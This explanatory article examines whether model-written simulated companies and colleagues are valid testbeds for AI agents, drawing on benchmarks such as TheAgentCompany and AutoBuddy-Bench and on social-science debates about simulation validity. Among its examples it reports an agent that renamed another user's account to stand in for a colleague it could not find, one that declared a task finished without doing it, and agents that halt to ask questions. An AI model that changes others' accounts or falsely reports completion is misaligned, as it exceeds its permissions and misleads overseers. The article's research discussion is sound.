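# The validity of model-written social simulations as tests of AI agents

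## What is a model-written social testbed?

A model-written social testbed is an artificial workplace, friendship or community in which researchers watch how an AI agent behaves. A language model writes most of the testbed's people, records and rules. Language models are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that have learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. An agent is a language model with tools that let it search a mailbox, edit a file or send an invoice, and it can take many such steps without a person directing each one. The testbed is the whole setting around the agent, including the tools it may use. Developers want to know how an agent acts among colleagues before real colleagues depend on it, and simulating those colleagues is usually the cheapest way to find out.

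In a hypothetical example, an agent handles expense claims for a twelve-person firm that fits out restaurant kitchens. A written rule requires an itemized receipt for any claim above 200 dollars. The sales manager files a 480-dollar claim for dinner with a client and attaches only the card slip. In a message to the agent, the manager says that the client matters and the month closes today, and asks it to please just put this one through. The agent can approve the claim, refuse it, ask for the receipt, or refer it to the bookkeeper.

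A language model can do four jobs in such a test. It can be the generator, which writes the details of the firm, such as the staff list, the expense rule, last year's claims and the sales manager's habit of filing late. It can play the people in the firm, for example by answering the agent's messages as the sales manager. Each simulated person is based on a persona, a written description of the character the model is to play. The model can also be the judge, which scores what the agent did, though an ordinary program can do this if the right answer is definite enough. Finally, it can be the tested agent, whose behavior the researcher wants to measure.

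A researcher can give all four of these jobs to the same model. The manager's pressure, the firm's paperwork, the agent's response and the verdict on it then all come out of the same training. This risks circularity, where a result rests on assumptions supplied by the kind of model under test. Researchers differ in how many of the jobs they give to models. Customer-service tests often use a model only to play the customer, while audits with Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing a model's conduct in made-up situations, have a model improvise nearly everything around the tested agent.

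### How an invented company is made

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's testbed, AutoBuddy-Bench, is built. The testbed measures whether an agent can work out what an office worker is obliged to do for other people, and then do it. The builders begin with a short specification of the line of business, the size of the workforce, the months to simulate and the software in use. The generator then takes four steps.

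1. A language model expands the specification into a company profile, and the generator compiles an exact population plan from it.
2. The generator creates positions: dated employment histories, roles, accounts, projects and outside parties. Each person's access to files follows from that history.
3. It fills the simulated months with events such as business transactions, payroll, reports and exchanges of messages, and stores them in a graph that a program can query as of any date.
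4. It turns the graph into mailboxes, chat channels, calendars and file libraries, and a language model writes the documents.

Code works out the correct outcome of each task from the company's records and rules. For example, a laboratory has a rule that staff may compare runs of a machine-learning experiment only if they used the same training data. Of three finished runs, Run B has the best result but used more data, so the right decision is to promote Run A. The agent sees the records and a colleague's request, but not the answer. A program then grades the work by comparing the workspace before and after, without using a model. The main results use a company simulated over six months, with 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees.

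On realism, Chen and colleagues report an automatic acceptance check that the task set is large and covers every task type, that each task has a required output, and that each request mentions whatever its correct answer depends on. This tests completeness and consistency, so an office quite unlike any real one could pass.

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) leaves far more to the model. A request can be as short as one sentence about what an organization does. The generator expands it into departments, roles, reporting lines and customers, using O\*NET and ESCO, the American and European catalogs of occupations, as a guide to what each job involves. It searches the web for professional guidance and worked examples, and invents the customer records. The simulated staff then message one another, hold meetings, delegate to assistant agents, send drafts back, and leave files that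 later work builds on. One such organization, Juniper Financial Modelling, also has twelve staff, and its files grew from 27 to 497 over 181 simulated days. The researchers extracted 406 assignments from this sort of activity in 23 organizations and edited them into a benchmark.

A single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote the firm Juniper, played both its professionals and their assistants, and judged the benchmark results of thirteen other models. Six of those thirteen were also OpenAI models.

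Wei and colleagues report much more human checking than Chen and colleagues do. They had 71 professionals comment on whether the tasks were realistic, clear and feasible, and on whether the scoring criteria were right; 394 of the final 406 tasks have such comments. However, the professionals reviewed only the assignments, not the organizations that had produced them, and the researchers kept adapting tasks afterwards without further human review. Wei and colleagues list validation against real professional practice as future work.

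Some indirect evidence supports OfficeTown. Wei and colleagues trained a small model on its tasks and then tested the model on GDPval, a set of work assignments written by experts in the relevant occupations. The model's score on 79 of those assignments rose from 65.75 to 73.65, so practice in invented offices carried over to work devised by people. But the model had learned from how stronger models handled the tasks, and it might have improved as much from good demonstrations that weren't set in an organization.

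### Colleagues and correspondence

In an older testbed, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, people wrote the tasks and a model plays the staff of an imaginary software startup. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours on 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. They filled the company's internal websites with data from real software projects and material they wrote themselves. The tested agent can message its colleagues over the company chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, plays each colleague from a profile of a few lines, using Sotopia, a platform for simulated characters. Sarah Johnson, for instance, is the 42-year-old chief technology officer, who plans technical strategy and oversees all technical projects.

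Most of the scoring in TheAgentCompany is plain code, but in 51 tasks the same Claude model can also act as judge when a keyword match is inconclusive. To check the simulated colleagues, Xu et al. went through all 41 tasks that involve them and found one run that had gone wrong, because of an ambiguous role description. This is reassuring about blunders, such as a colleague giving out the wrong file name, but it would take a comparison with executives to show whether Sarah Johnson answers as a busy executive would. Xu et al. concede that the tasks came mostly from introspection by people who knew such workplaces and may not match what companies do.

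In LEGION, a testbed for agents that investigate break-ins to company computers, a model writes the company's correspondence before the simulation starts and writes nothing while it runs. The paper, *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), includes the prompts. They give Claude Sonnet the invented company's name, description, size and departments, and ask for five email scenarios per department, each with two to four participants and three to five messages, in a "professional tone specific to this industry". Further prompts ask for urgent exchanges, exchanges between departments, and a catalog of files, about 15 percent of them labeled confidential. So the emails of Meridian Healthcare Partners, an invented hospital network with some 300 employees, reflect how Claude Sonnet writes such emails when prompted.

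Once the simulation runs, a random engine, not a model, controls Meridian's employees. It fills in the templates and picks 60 percent of recipients from the sender's own department, 30 percent from an adjacent one and 10 percent from anywhere. It also produces logins, file access and network traffic, and the builders hide an attack in the resulting data.

Amouyal and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's judgments by hand and agreed with 98. They report no similar check of the simulated company. They write that an exact simulation of a company is "near impossible" without taking a real company's logs, but argue that theirs is close enough to be useful. That may be true for the skill they measure, picking out an attack from a large amount of ordinary activity, if the simulated activity resembles real activity in the ways that matter to an investigator.

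### What the generator decides

None of these four teams reports comparing its company with a real one. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) instead reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records that a real company had donated. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, then picked out the materials an agent would need for eight tasks. Agents met 76.7 percent of the scoring criteria when given an expert's selection, and 68.0 percent when given everything the employee could see, often hundreds of files. Swapping one expert's selection for the other's on the same task changed the score by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. The experts could not add or rewrite anything, whereas a generator has far more freedom. Hua and Lian did not measure how that freedom affects scores.

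In the twelve-person firm, the latitude looks like this:

| Part of the test | What the generator might write | What it might as plausibly have written |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | No receipt, no payment above 200 dollars | The same, but a manager may waive it in writing |
| Past practice | Every earlier claim has its receipt | A third of paid claims lack one, and nobody objected |
| The sales manager | Senior, hurried, friendly | New to the job, apologetic, sure to find the receipt tomorrow |
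| The bookkeeper | Answers within minutes | Away until after the month closes |
| The right answer | Hold the claim and ask for the receipt | Pay the claim and flag it |

An agent that holds the claim in the left-hand version is following a clear rule that everyone in the office follows. In the right-hand version, the same action might be a mistake, or at least a nuisance. Past practice is probably the easiest row to get wrong, because a generator asked for an expense policy and a year of claims may well produce claims that obey the policy.

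The last row matters as much as the others, and AutoBuddy-Bench contains an example of it. One employee receives two requests from the same colleague on the same day. The email asks for every unsent invoice with a balance of 1,500 or more to be sent, whatever its due date. The chat message asks for the unsent invoices that are already past due. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna took these for two versions of one instruction, asked which rule applied, and sent nothing. It scored zero on both because the builders designed them as separate tasks. A human clerk might well have asked the same question. Pairs like this are a common reason why models stop and ask, and 29 percent of all attempts at the business-system tasks end that way. The score does not show how much of this is due to excessive caution in the models and how much to the odd way the colleague's requests are written.

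### Why researchers use invented worlds

The first advantage of a model-written testbed is its low cost. Xu and colleagues put the price of one exchange with a simulated colleague at 2.4 cents at most, and no human colleague would do hundreds of repeated runs at that price. A generator also reduces the time spent writing tasks, which took people seventeen hours each.

Privacy is the next obstacle. Real mailboxes and security logs contain private information about other people, so companies seldom release them. Even with a willing donor, Hua and Lian had to remove identities and rewrite the records until none matched a real product, filing or person. Amouyal and colleagues add that when real security logs are available for testing, researchers often have to infer which events belonged to an attack. In an invented company, researchers know which events those are because they put the attack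 there. Chen and colleagues likewise value made-up ledgers because code can compute the correct total.

A researcher can also reset an invented company and start the next agent in the same situation, which is impossible in a real office. Other teams can reuse the company too. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adopted Xu and colleagues' startup, including its model-played employees, and added more than 18,000 software tools. Such reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also carries any peculiarities of the first company into the next benchmark.

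Mistakes in a simulation also do no harm. An agent that emails the wrong invoices in AutoBuddy-Bench embarrasses nobody, and Wei and colleagues keep their agents away from real financial, legal, clinical and employment decisions. This is an almost decisive reason to use simulations for tests of misconduct. Testing whether an agent will give in to a manager requires someone to pressure it repeatedly to let through a claim that should be rejected.

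### Two inferences from one simulation

People draw two quite different conclusions from simulations of this kind, and the same run can seem to support both.

One conclusion is about human society. Suppose a researcher fills the twelve-person firm with model-played staff, counts how often they bend the receipt rule for a manager, and reports that small firms bend rules for managers. That conclusion is only as reliable as the simulated staff's resemblance to real people. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation with language models, warns that believable dialogue does not establish construct validity, which means that a simulation measures what it claims to measure (here, how people decide). *Too Human to Model* (2025) rates such simulations as strong for helping a group reach a shared understanding of a problem, but much weaker for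 forecasting how a social system will behave.

The other conclusion is that the agent, having approved the claim in the simulation, may approve such claims in a real office. This requires the simulated firm to present the agent with the same problem as a real office would, in whatever respects affect the agent's behavior, but the staff need not otherwise be realistic. A crude sales manager might be enough if the agent reacts only to the rule and the sender's rank, while even a very realistic one might not be if the agent reacts to some detail that the generator left out. Criticism of the first inference therefore does not automatically apply to the second. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) limits its argument to models that stand in for individual people, with results read at the group level, and explicitly excludes agents working on tasks.

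All four invented companies serve the second purpose, and Wei and colleagues state that theirs are not authoritative representations of occupations or institutions. Some findings of this kind hardly depend on how realistic the staff are. For example, an agent in TheAgentCompany could not find the colleague it had to question, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's and carried on.

Other findings rely on the first inference implicitly. As an example of missing social skills, Xu and colleagues describe an agent that asked a simulated colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named a woman on the frontend team, and the agent declared the task finished without writing to her. Xu and colleagues remark that a human would have gone and talked to her. That is very likely true, but no humans did the tasks, for lack of resources, so the judgment rests on a guess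 about people. The expense claim has the same difficulty. Before anyone can score the agent for paying 480 dollars against a card slip, someone has to decide what a good bookkeeper does when the sales manager is in a hurry, and a generator will supply an answer whether or not anyone has checked it against bookkeepers.

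## What does social science ask of a simulation?

Social scientists were simulating societies decades before language models existed, and they have long disagreed about what these simulations, called agent-based models, can show. An agent in this older sense is any simulated individual, often just a mark on a grid, and involves no AI. The researcher gives each agent a simple rule, lets the agents react to one another, and observes the pattern that results.

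### Growing a pattern

The best-known of these models is about segregated neighborhoods. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line. Each counted as dissatisfied unless at least half of its eight nearest neighbors, four on either side, were of its own kind. Dissatisfied members moved to the nearest place that met this condition. At first 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves none were, and the line formed six solid blocks. On average, 81.5 percent of a member's neighbors were now of its own kind, although the rule required only half. Alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied every member, but the moves didn't produce that pattern.

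So in Schelling's model, a fairly mild preference is enough to produce severe segregation. Schelling did not claim that American cities became segregated this way. He left out organized discrimination and differences in income, and acknowledged that the process he studied might rank third in importance, behind both.

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built a more detailed simulation, Sugarscape, in 1996. Its inhabitants move around a grid where sugar grows and eat the sugar to stay alive. Some see farther than others, and some burn sugar faster. Simple rules like these produced a society with a few rich members and many poor ones, and further rules produced trade networks and epidemics.

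*Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) summarizes the case for agent-based modeling in a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Epstein was criticizing a common kind of explanation in economics, which shows that nobody would gain by departing alone from some state of affairs. This explains why the state lasts, but not how ordinary people, with limited information and nobody directing them, could have reached it. A simulation that reaches the state from simple rules shows that those rules are enough to produce it.

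A simulation that fails to reproduce a pattern can be just as informative. Epstein describes an attempt to reproduce the history of Long House Valley in Arizona, which the Anasazi people farmed until they disappeared from the valley around 1300. The researchers reconstructed the valley's water, droughts and potential maize harvests year by year, and simulated households used these conditions to choose their homes and plots. The simulated population crashed around 1300, as the real one did, but did not disappear. The valley could apparently still have fed some people, so something besides a lack of food, perhaps the Anasazi's institutions or culture, probably helped drive them out.

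Epstein was clear from the start that the motto does not hold in reverse. Rules that generate a pattern are only a candidate explanation of it. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a very convincing fern. It draws the tip, a few outer branches, a piece of root, and then more of the tip, which is not how ferns grow.

### Two rules with the same total

This difficulty is called equifinality. Different mechanisms can produce the same overall outcome, so researchers cannot tell the mechanisms apart from the outcome alone. Suppose that staff at the twelve-person firm that fits out restaurant kitchens file 24 claims without a receipt in one quarter, and the bookkeeper pays 12 of them. One researcher simulates a bookkeeper who defers to rank and pays whatever managers file. Another simulates a bookkeeper who skips checks under time pressure and pays whatever arrives in the last week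 of a month.

| Claims without a receipt | Filed | Paid under the rank rule | Paid under the deadline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, last week of the month | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Managers, earlier in the month | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Other staff, last week of the month | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Other staff, earlier in the month | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Both simulations match the firm's total exactly, but at least one of them is wrong about the bookkeeper. The mistake matters once somebody acts on it. If the firm moves its filing deadline a week earlier, so that no claims arrive at month's end, the simulation with the rank rule still predicts 12 paid claims, while the one with the deadline rule predicts none.

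The same problem arises when the bookkeeper is an AI agent under test. A developer who sees only that the agent paid half of the claims can't tell whether it gives in to managers or gets careless when rushed, and each problem needs a different fix.

In Schelling's checkerboard model, people who only want some neighbors like themselves end up almost as segregated as people who refuse to be outnumbered. He first used his usual rule, under which each counter needed at least half its neighbors to be of its own color. After the moves, about four-fifths of the average counter's neighbors were of its own color, and about 40 percent of counters had no neighbor of the other color. He then tried a rule under which each counter needed three neighbors of its own color in the eight surrounding squares, regardless of how many were of the other color. Just over 75 percent of neighbors were now alike, and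 38 percent of counters had no neighbor of the other color. Schelling warned that one usually cannot infer individual motives from such patterns.

### Why a good fit is not proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can certify a model of nature as "verified" or "validated", because such a model is never a closed system, one in which the modeler knows every factor that matters. They were writing about models of groundwater and nuclear waste sites, which government agencies wanted scientists to certify in this way.

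Their example is a person who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but didn't provide for that. So a prediction may fail because of something outside the model. A successful prediction doesn't show that the model is correct either, just as finding the person at home working doesn't show that it is raining. Two errors in a model can also cancel each other out, so that it fits well for the wrong reasons.

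Oreskes and colleagues support their logical argument with a review of five follow-up studies, which compared groundwater models' forecasts with what had happened some years later. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Some had misrepresented the system, and in other cases conditions had changed in ways the modelers did not foresee.

Taken literally, the logical argument applies to every scientific theory, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it is no special reason to distrust simulations. It is a reason not to treat validity as something a model either has or lacks. On their account, evidence can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree, and a wide variety of successful comparisons supports it more than many comparisons of one kind. Ecologists had not agreed about validation either. Rykiel (1996) found that some authors called it essential and others called it impossible.

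Societies pose a further problem that aquifers do not, because people find out about policies and adapt to them. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past behavior may break down as soon as a government relies on them to choose a new policy. Suppose the deadline rule describes the bookkeeper correctly, and the firm makes the practice official by announcing that claims filed in the last week need no receipt. A simulation in which the staff go on filing as before predicts that the firm will still pay 12 claims. Real employees would soon learn to hold their claims until the last week, and the firm would pay all 24.

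Agent-based modelers see this partly as an argument in their favor. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, grants that forecasting a total may not require knowing how individuals decide. But changing the outcome by changing what people know or expect does require it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could calculate what level of vaccination would protect a population, but that calculation didn't show them how to persuade frightened or misinformed people to accept the vaccine. This is a good reason to model individuals, but a model whose individuals follow fixed rules can still mispredict the effects of a new policy, because the policy may change those rules.

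### How modelers check their work

Simulation researchers have developed several checks in reply to these objections. They distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the program does what its author intended, a less demanding sense of the word than Oreskes and colleagues use. Validation tests whether the results are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. The simulation researcher Robert Sargent called this kind of accuracy operational validity, and tied it to a particular use and range of conditions. A simulation of the kitchen firm might be accurate enough for planning the bookkeeper's workload but useless for detecting fraud.

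Verification matters in practice. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that researchers who tried to replicate published agent-based models almost never could, and that some findings resulted from software bugs.

Calibration means adjusting a model's unknown numbers until its output matches known data. But a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any data. The usual safeguard is to calibrate on one part of the data and test on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that modelers nearly always have to adjust the model again during the test stage, so that stage becomes further calibration instead of a test.

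In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher changes the assumptions one after another to see which of them the result depends on. Schelling did this by hand. When he moved the counters in a different order, he got a different map but much the same degree of segregation. When he lowered the demand from half of one's neighbors to about a third, most of the segregation disappeared, and the ratio of like to unlike neighbors fell from more than 4 to below 1.5. His conclusion therefore depends on how strong people's preferences are and hardly at all on the order of moves. The drawback is that the number of runs needed for a full analysis grows exponentially with the number of assumptions.

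The most direct answer to equifinality is to require a model to match several patterns at once. The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues popularized this approach as pattern-oriented modeling. In the kitchen firm, the managers' share distinguishes the two rules where the total does not, because the rank rule pays all 12 of the managers' claims and the deadline rule pays 6. Epstein gives a real example, Axtell's model of how companies form. Axtell required it to reproduce the skewed distribution of company sizes, the distribution of growth rates, and the way growth becomes steadier as companies get larger. He knew of no other theory built up from individual people that met all these requirements. Another mechanism might still meet them, but the more patterns a model has to match, the fewer rivals are likely to remain.

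Researchers can also rebuild one model inside another. In 1996 Axtell, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and colleagues used Sugarscape to recreate Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, a procedure they called docking. If both programs give the same result, it is probably not an accident of one team's code, but the match doesn't show that either program resembles people. As Larooij and Törnberg point out, a comparison with an earlier model is only as good as the evidence behind that model.

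### Three kinds of validity

When social scientists ask whether a test or simulation is valid, they may mean quite different things. The expense claim shows the difference:

- **Face validity** means that the setting looks plausible to an observer. An experienced bookkeeper reads the sales manager's messages and finds nothing odd in them.
- **Construct validity**, again, means measuring what the test claims to measure. In a test of resistance to pressure from superiors, agents should do worse as the pressure rises, and none should fail merely because it could not open an attachment.
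- **Predictive validity** means that results in the test agree with later behavior outside it. The agents that pay the most unsupported claims in the invented firm are also the ones that pay the most in real firms.

None of these kinds of validity guarantees the others. A simulated office can be realistic in every detail and still mainly measure how well an agent reads long files. An exercise that any accountant would recognize as artificial could still predict quite well which agents give in. Face validity is by far the easiest to check, since a reader only has to judge whether the simulation looks realistic, and this partly explains why it is so common.

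### Do language models make validation easier?

Critics of agent-based models have long complained that the individuals in them are too simple because they don't tell stories, hold grudges or persuade each other in conversation. Simulated people played by a language model can do all of this, or at least the model can write text in which they appear to, so the new simulations seem to fix this weakness.

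Larooij and Törnberg examined whether the evidence for these simulations had improved as they came to look more realistic. From a literature search in March 2025, they selected 35 papers in which several agents played by language models interact and the stated aim is to reproduce human social behavior. Fifteen of the papers relied solely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their primary method of validation. These assessments include asking experts, crowd workers or another language model whether the behavior seems believable, and noting a general resemblance to a familiar social pattern. One person classified the papers, so a few may be misclassified, but a second reviewer would probably find the same overall pattern.

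About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based models, but they often compared the wrong thing. Showing that posts are written in a realistic style does little to validate a simulation of how a social media algorithm affects its users. Checking how often users share what they see would be better. Objective comparisons also tended to reveal differences that casual readers had missed. The models' conversations were longer, more polite and more articulate than real ones. In one simulation of the discussion site Reddit, early likes and dislikes influenced later reactions more strongly than they do among people.

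The review is about the first of the two inferences, from a simulation to human society. Larooij and Törnberg excluded papers that were mainly about completing tasks, so their figures do not cover testbeds such as TheAgentCompany or AutoBuddy-Bench. But builders of testbeds can make the same mistake. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes a habit of checking that the individual agents are believable and then treating the whole simulation as validated. A convincing sales manager and a convincing bookkeeper do not make a convincing firm if, for instance, they talk only about the claim.

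Language models also bring difficulties that older simulations did not have. Anyone can work out by hand what Schelling's rule does, but nobody can read the rule by which a language model decides to pay a claim. Larooij and Törnberg add that the models have learned from the scientific literature. When simulated citizens sort themselves into like-minded groups, the pattern may result from their interactions, or the model may be repeating a finding that appears often in its training text. This weakens one of the most popular checks, whether a simulation reproduces well-known social patterns, because those patterns are the most likely to be in the training text.

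### Too human to model

*Too Human to Model* develops a different objection, which would remain even if the models had no technical faults. It starts from a classic model by Frank Bass, published in 1969, of how a new product spreads. If *F* is the share of the population that already has the product, then the share that adopts it at a given time is

*f* = (*p* + *qF*) × (1 − *F*)

where *p* stands for the influence of advertising and *q* for the influence of people who already own the product. With *p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.15 and a fifth of the population already owning it, the formula gives (0.01 + 0.03) × 0.8 = 0.032, so about 3 percent of the population would adopt it in the next year. Everything in the model is visible, and anyone can see what happens when *q* rises.

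The thought experiment replaces this formula with a hundred simulated persons, among them Novy, who loves new gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. A step in Bass's model is a year, while a conversation lasts minutes, so one chat has to stand for a year of changing opinions. If Novy and Stony talk freely, they will spend much of the chat on unrelated topics such as the weather. If the researcher tells them to discuss the product, that begins to script the result. Telling them to buy once enough friends have bought would work well, but it would reduce the model to a simple rule to which the conversations contribute nothing. Stony may also give in for reasons that have no human counterpart, for example because Novy mentions a time they saw the product working together that never took place. The resulting simulation is too wordy to reveal a mechanism, and the researcher controls it too closely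 for it to pass for real life.

This argument is persuasive for slow changes in large populations, where the researcher wants to understand the pattern as a whole. It is much less persuasive against a test in which one agent deals with one hurried manager. *Too Human to Model* itself recommends language models where the wording matters, the conversation takes place in natural time and the characters need to stay the same. An argument over a receipt meets all three conditions. OfficeTown's simulation of 181 days of office life fits them less well, since real colleagues would change their habits over half a year.

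### Experiments inside the simulation

Researchers can still study some mechanisms even though language models are opaque. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each suspected mechanism as an experimental intervention. The researcher first builds a baseline world and checks that the outcome has room to move in either direction. The researcher then adds one sentence to every agent's profile, for example one that makes households averse to being in the minority, and predicts the direction of the effect in advance. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the rest of each profile and the order of events. The difference in outcome between the two versions measures the sentence's effect. Finally, the researcher reads the record of the run to check whether the effect came about through the suspected mechanism.

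Liu and colleagues tested 23 candidate rules this way in four worlds taken from established social science. For 12 of the rules, the whole 90 percent uncertainty interval lay in the predicted direction. In the world based on Schelling's subject, an aversion to being in the minority most consistently widened the gap between the rates at which white and Black households moved away, and a preference for integration most clearly narrowed it.

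In one simulated public-goods game, where players choose how much to pay into a common pot, different wordings of the same dislike of inequality could push contributions in opposite directions. Moving a sentence within the profile could also change its effect. A human trait doesn't change with the wording used to describe it, so a study that uses one wording may be measuring the effect of that wording rather than the trait. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes the wider point that small changes in design can reverse a simulation's conclusion.

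Another world was about generosity spreading from person to person. Contributions sometimes changed in the first round, before anyone had seen what a partner did, so the agents must have been responding to the instruction itself. Someone who saw only the final totals would have concluded that generosity had spread. The method can therefore expose a false explanation inside the simulated world, which is an advance on just observing a familiar pattern. As Liu and colleagues say, the method cannot replace a comparison with people.

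### Does successful prediction settle the matter?

Defenders of these simulations can reply that the simulations often predict what people do, and that a method with a good record deserves some trust even if nobody fully understands it. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the general case in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They name five obstacles that they consider tractable. Simulated people differ too little from one another, reflect biases about social groups, and tend to say what the user wants to hear. Their answers may look human but come from a very unhuman process, and accuracy in one setting may not carry over to another. Anthis and colleagues think the method is already good enough for exploratory research and for developing theories, though they admit that results so far are limited and that few social scientists have adopted it.

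The strongest evidence on their side comes from studies in which a language model predicts the results of experiments on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Hewitt and colleagues asked a model to estimate the treatment effects in 70 survey experiments, meaning how much a given message or condition changed people's answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.85, which is very high for social science, although the predicted effects were too large. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people at length and built a simulated version of each. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a large American social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later.

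A third study, by Cui and colleagues, is less encouraging. Across 156 experiments in psychology and management, the correlation was only about 0.5. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the original main effects, but they also produced a significant effect in up to 83 percent of cases where the original studies had found none. Each figure is the highest among several models. If a single model had both rates, its significant results would be almost useless for judging whether an effect exists in people, because it would produce them about as often whether or not the original study had found an effect. A high replication rate is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's false-positive rate.

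*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper from 2026, accepts the best of these predictive results. It notes that the high correlations extend to experiments later than the model's training data, so the model cannot simply have memorized the answers. Its argument is that even perfect prediction would not show why the simulated people behave as they do. At least three processes could lie behind the same result. Suppose the simulated staff of the kitchen firm gradually come to let managers off the receipt rule:

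- The model may have read a great many stories about offices in which bosses bend the rules, and may be reproducing the usual plot.
- The bookkeeper's persona may say "eager to please", in which case the model is following an instruction.
- The habit may have developed through the staff's dealings with one another, for example because one exception became a precedent that others cited.

Only the last of these would be a discovery about how groups come to bend rules. We cannot tell from the number of claims paid which process was at work, and often a mixture of them would fit equally well. This is equifinality again, but here two of the processes belong to the language model and have no counterpart in the firm. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) likewise reports that when a simulation produces something interesting, researchers usually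 find it very hard to tell which component was responsible.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The experiments on prediction establish that language models contain much information about how people respond, on average, to short written materials. A charity choosing between two appeal letters could reasonably use a model to pick the more promising one, then try it on real donors, without knowing why the letter works. The argument about mechanisms establishes that a good forecast cannot by itself justify a claim about causes. It does not show that such forecasts are wrong, and the position paper explicitly leaves room for them. The difference between forecasting and explaining matters most when conditions change, as in the Lucas critique. If the kitchen firm wants to know what will happen to its receipt rule when it grows to two hundred people, it has no past results of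 its own to check a prediction against, and the answer will depend on which process was producing the behavior. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* likewise recommends that researchers treat agreement with human averages as insufficient evidence and routinely examine the mechanism.

For researchers who only want an accurate estimate, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones. In a hypothetical case, a model simulates 10,000 bookkeepers, and 60 percent of them pay the claim. The researcher also puts the question to 500 real bookkeepers and has the model predict each of their answers. If the predictions are 8 points too high on average, the corrected estimate is 52 percent. As long as the 500 are a fair sample of the profession, the model's errors do not bias the estimate,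 and if its predictions are good, the estimate is more precise than one based on the 500 alone. The researcher still has to find real bookkeepers and ask them this particular question, because showing that the model was accurate on a related question, as most studies do, does not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

The predictive record leaves a large gap for tests of AI agents, because the respondents in these surveys answer alone, usually once, and nobody argues with them. The sales manager in a testbed must respond to whatever the tested agent writes, perhaps for ten messages in a row. A model might predict very accurately how many managers would file a $480 claim without a receipt, and still play a manager who apologizes and withdraws the claim at the agent's first objection.

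## Do invented organizations and relationships have the structure of real ones?

A simulated firm can be unrealistic even if all its employees argue like real people. The bookkeeper might answer every message within a minute, the office might be as busy on Sunday as on Tuesday, and all twelve employees might know the expense rule by heart. These are properties of the firm as a whole, and a researcher can measure most of them.

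| Question | Something to measure | In the kitchen firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who talks to whom? | Which pairs exchange messages, and how often both sides write | Whether the sales manager writes to all eleven colleagues or mostly to three |
| In what rhythm? | Activity by hour and weekday, and how much of it comes in bursts | A rush of claims at month's end, then silence |
| Who knows what? | Which facts each person has, and how they spread | Whether the fitters have heard of the 200-dollar rule |
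| How far does practice depart from the chart and the rules? | Contacts outside the reporting lines, and cases that break a written rule | How many paid claims lack a receipt |

Some of this structure can be compared with good published measurements of human behavior. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) studied one month of email among 241,718 Microsoft employees, together with their reporting lines. It divided the company into 88 teams averaging more than 2,000 people each. About 9 percent of pairs within a team exchanged at least one email that month, against 0.2 percent of pairs from different teams. Most contacts still crossed team boundaries, because each team is a small part of the company. In 31 percent of cases where one employee emailed another, the second also emailed the first.

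People mostly emailed each other more the closer they were in the reporting lines, but those near the top and bottom of a team had more direct contact than a steady decline with distance would predict. Josephs and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each team's organization chart from its email. Two published methods, each with its own theory of how rank shapes communication, did no better overall than a crude baseline. The same exercise would make a good test of an invented company. If a program could easily reconstruct the chart from the messages, the company's communication would be more orderly than Microsoft's.

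Organizational researchers have long distinguished a company's formal hierarchy of defined roles and chains of command from its informal one, the real pattern of contacts that grows out of daily dealings and shared norms. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) draws on this work to design synthetic companies.

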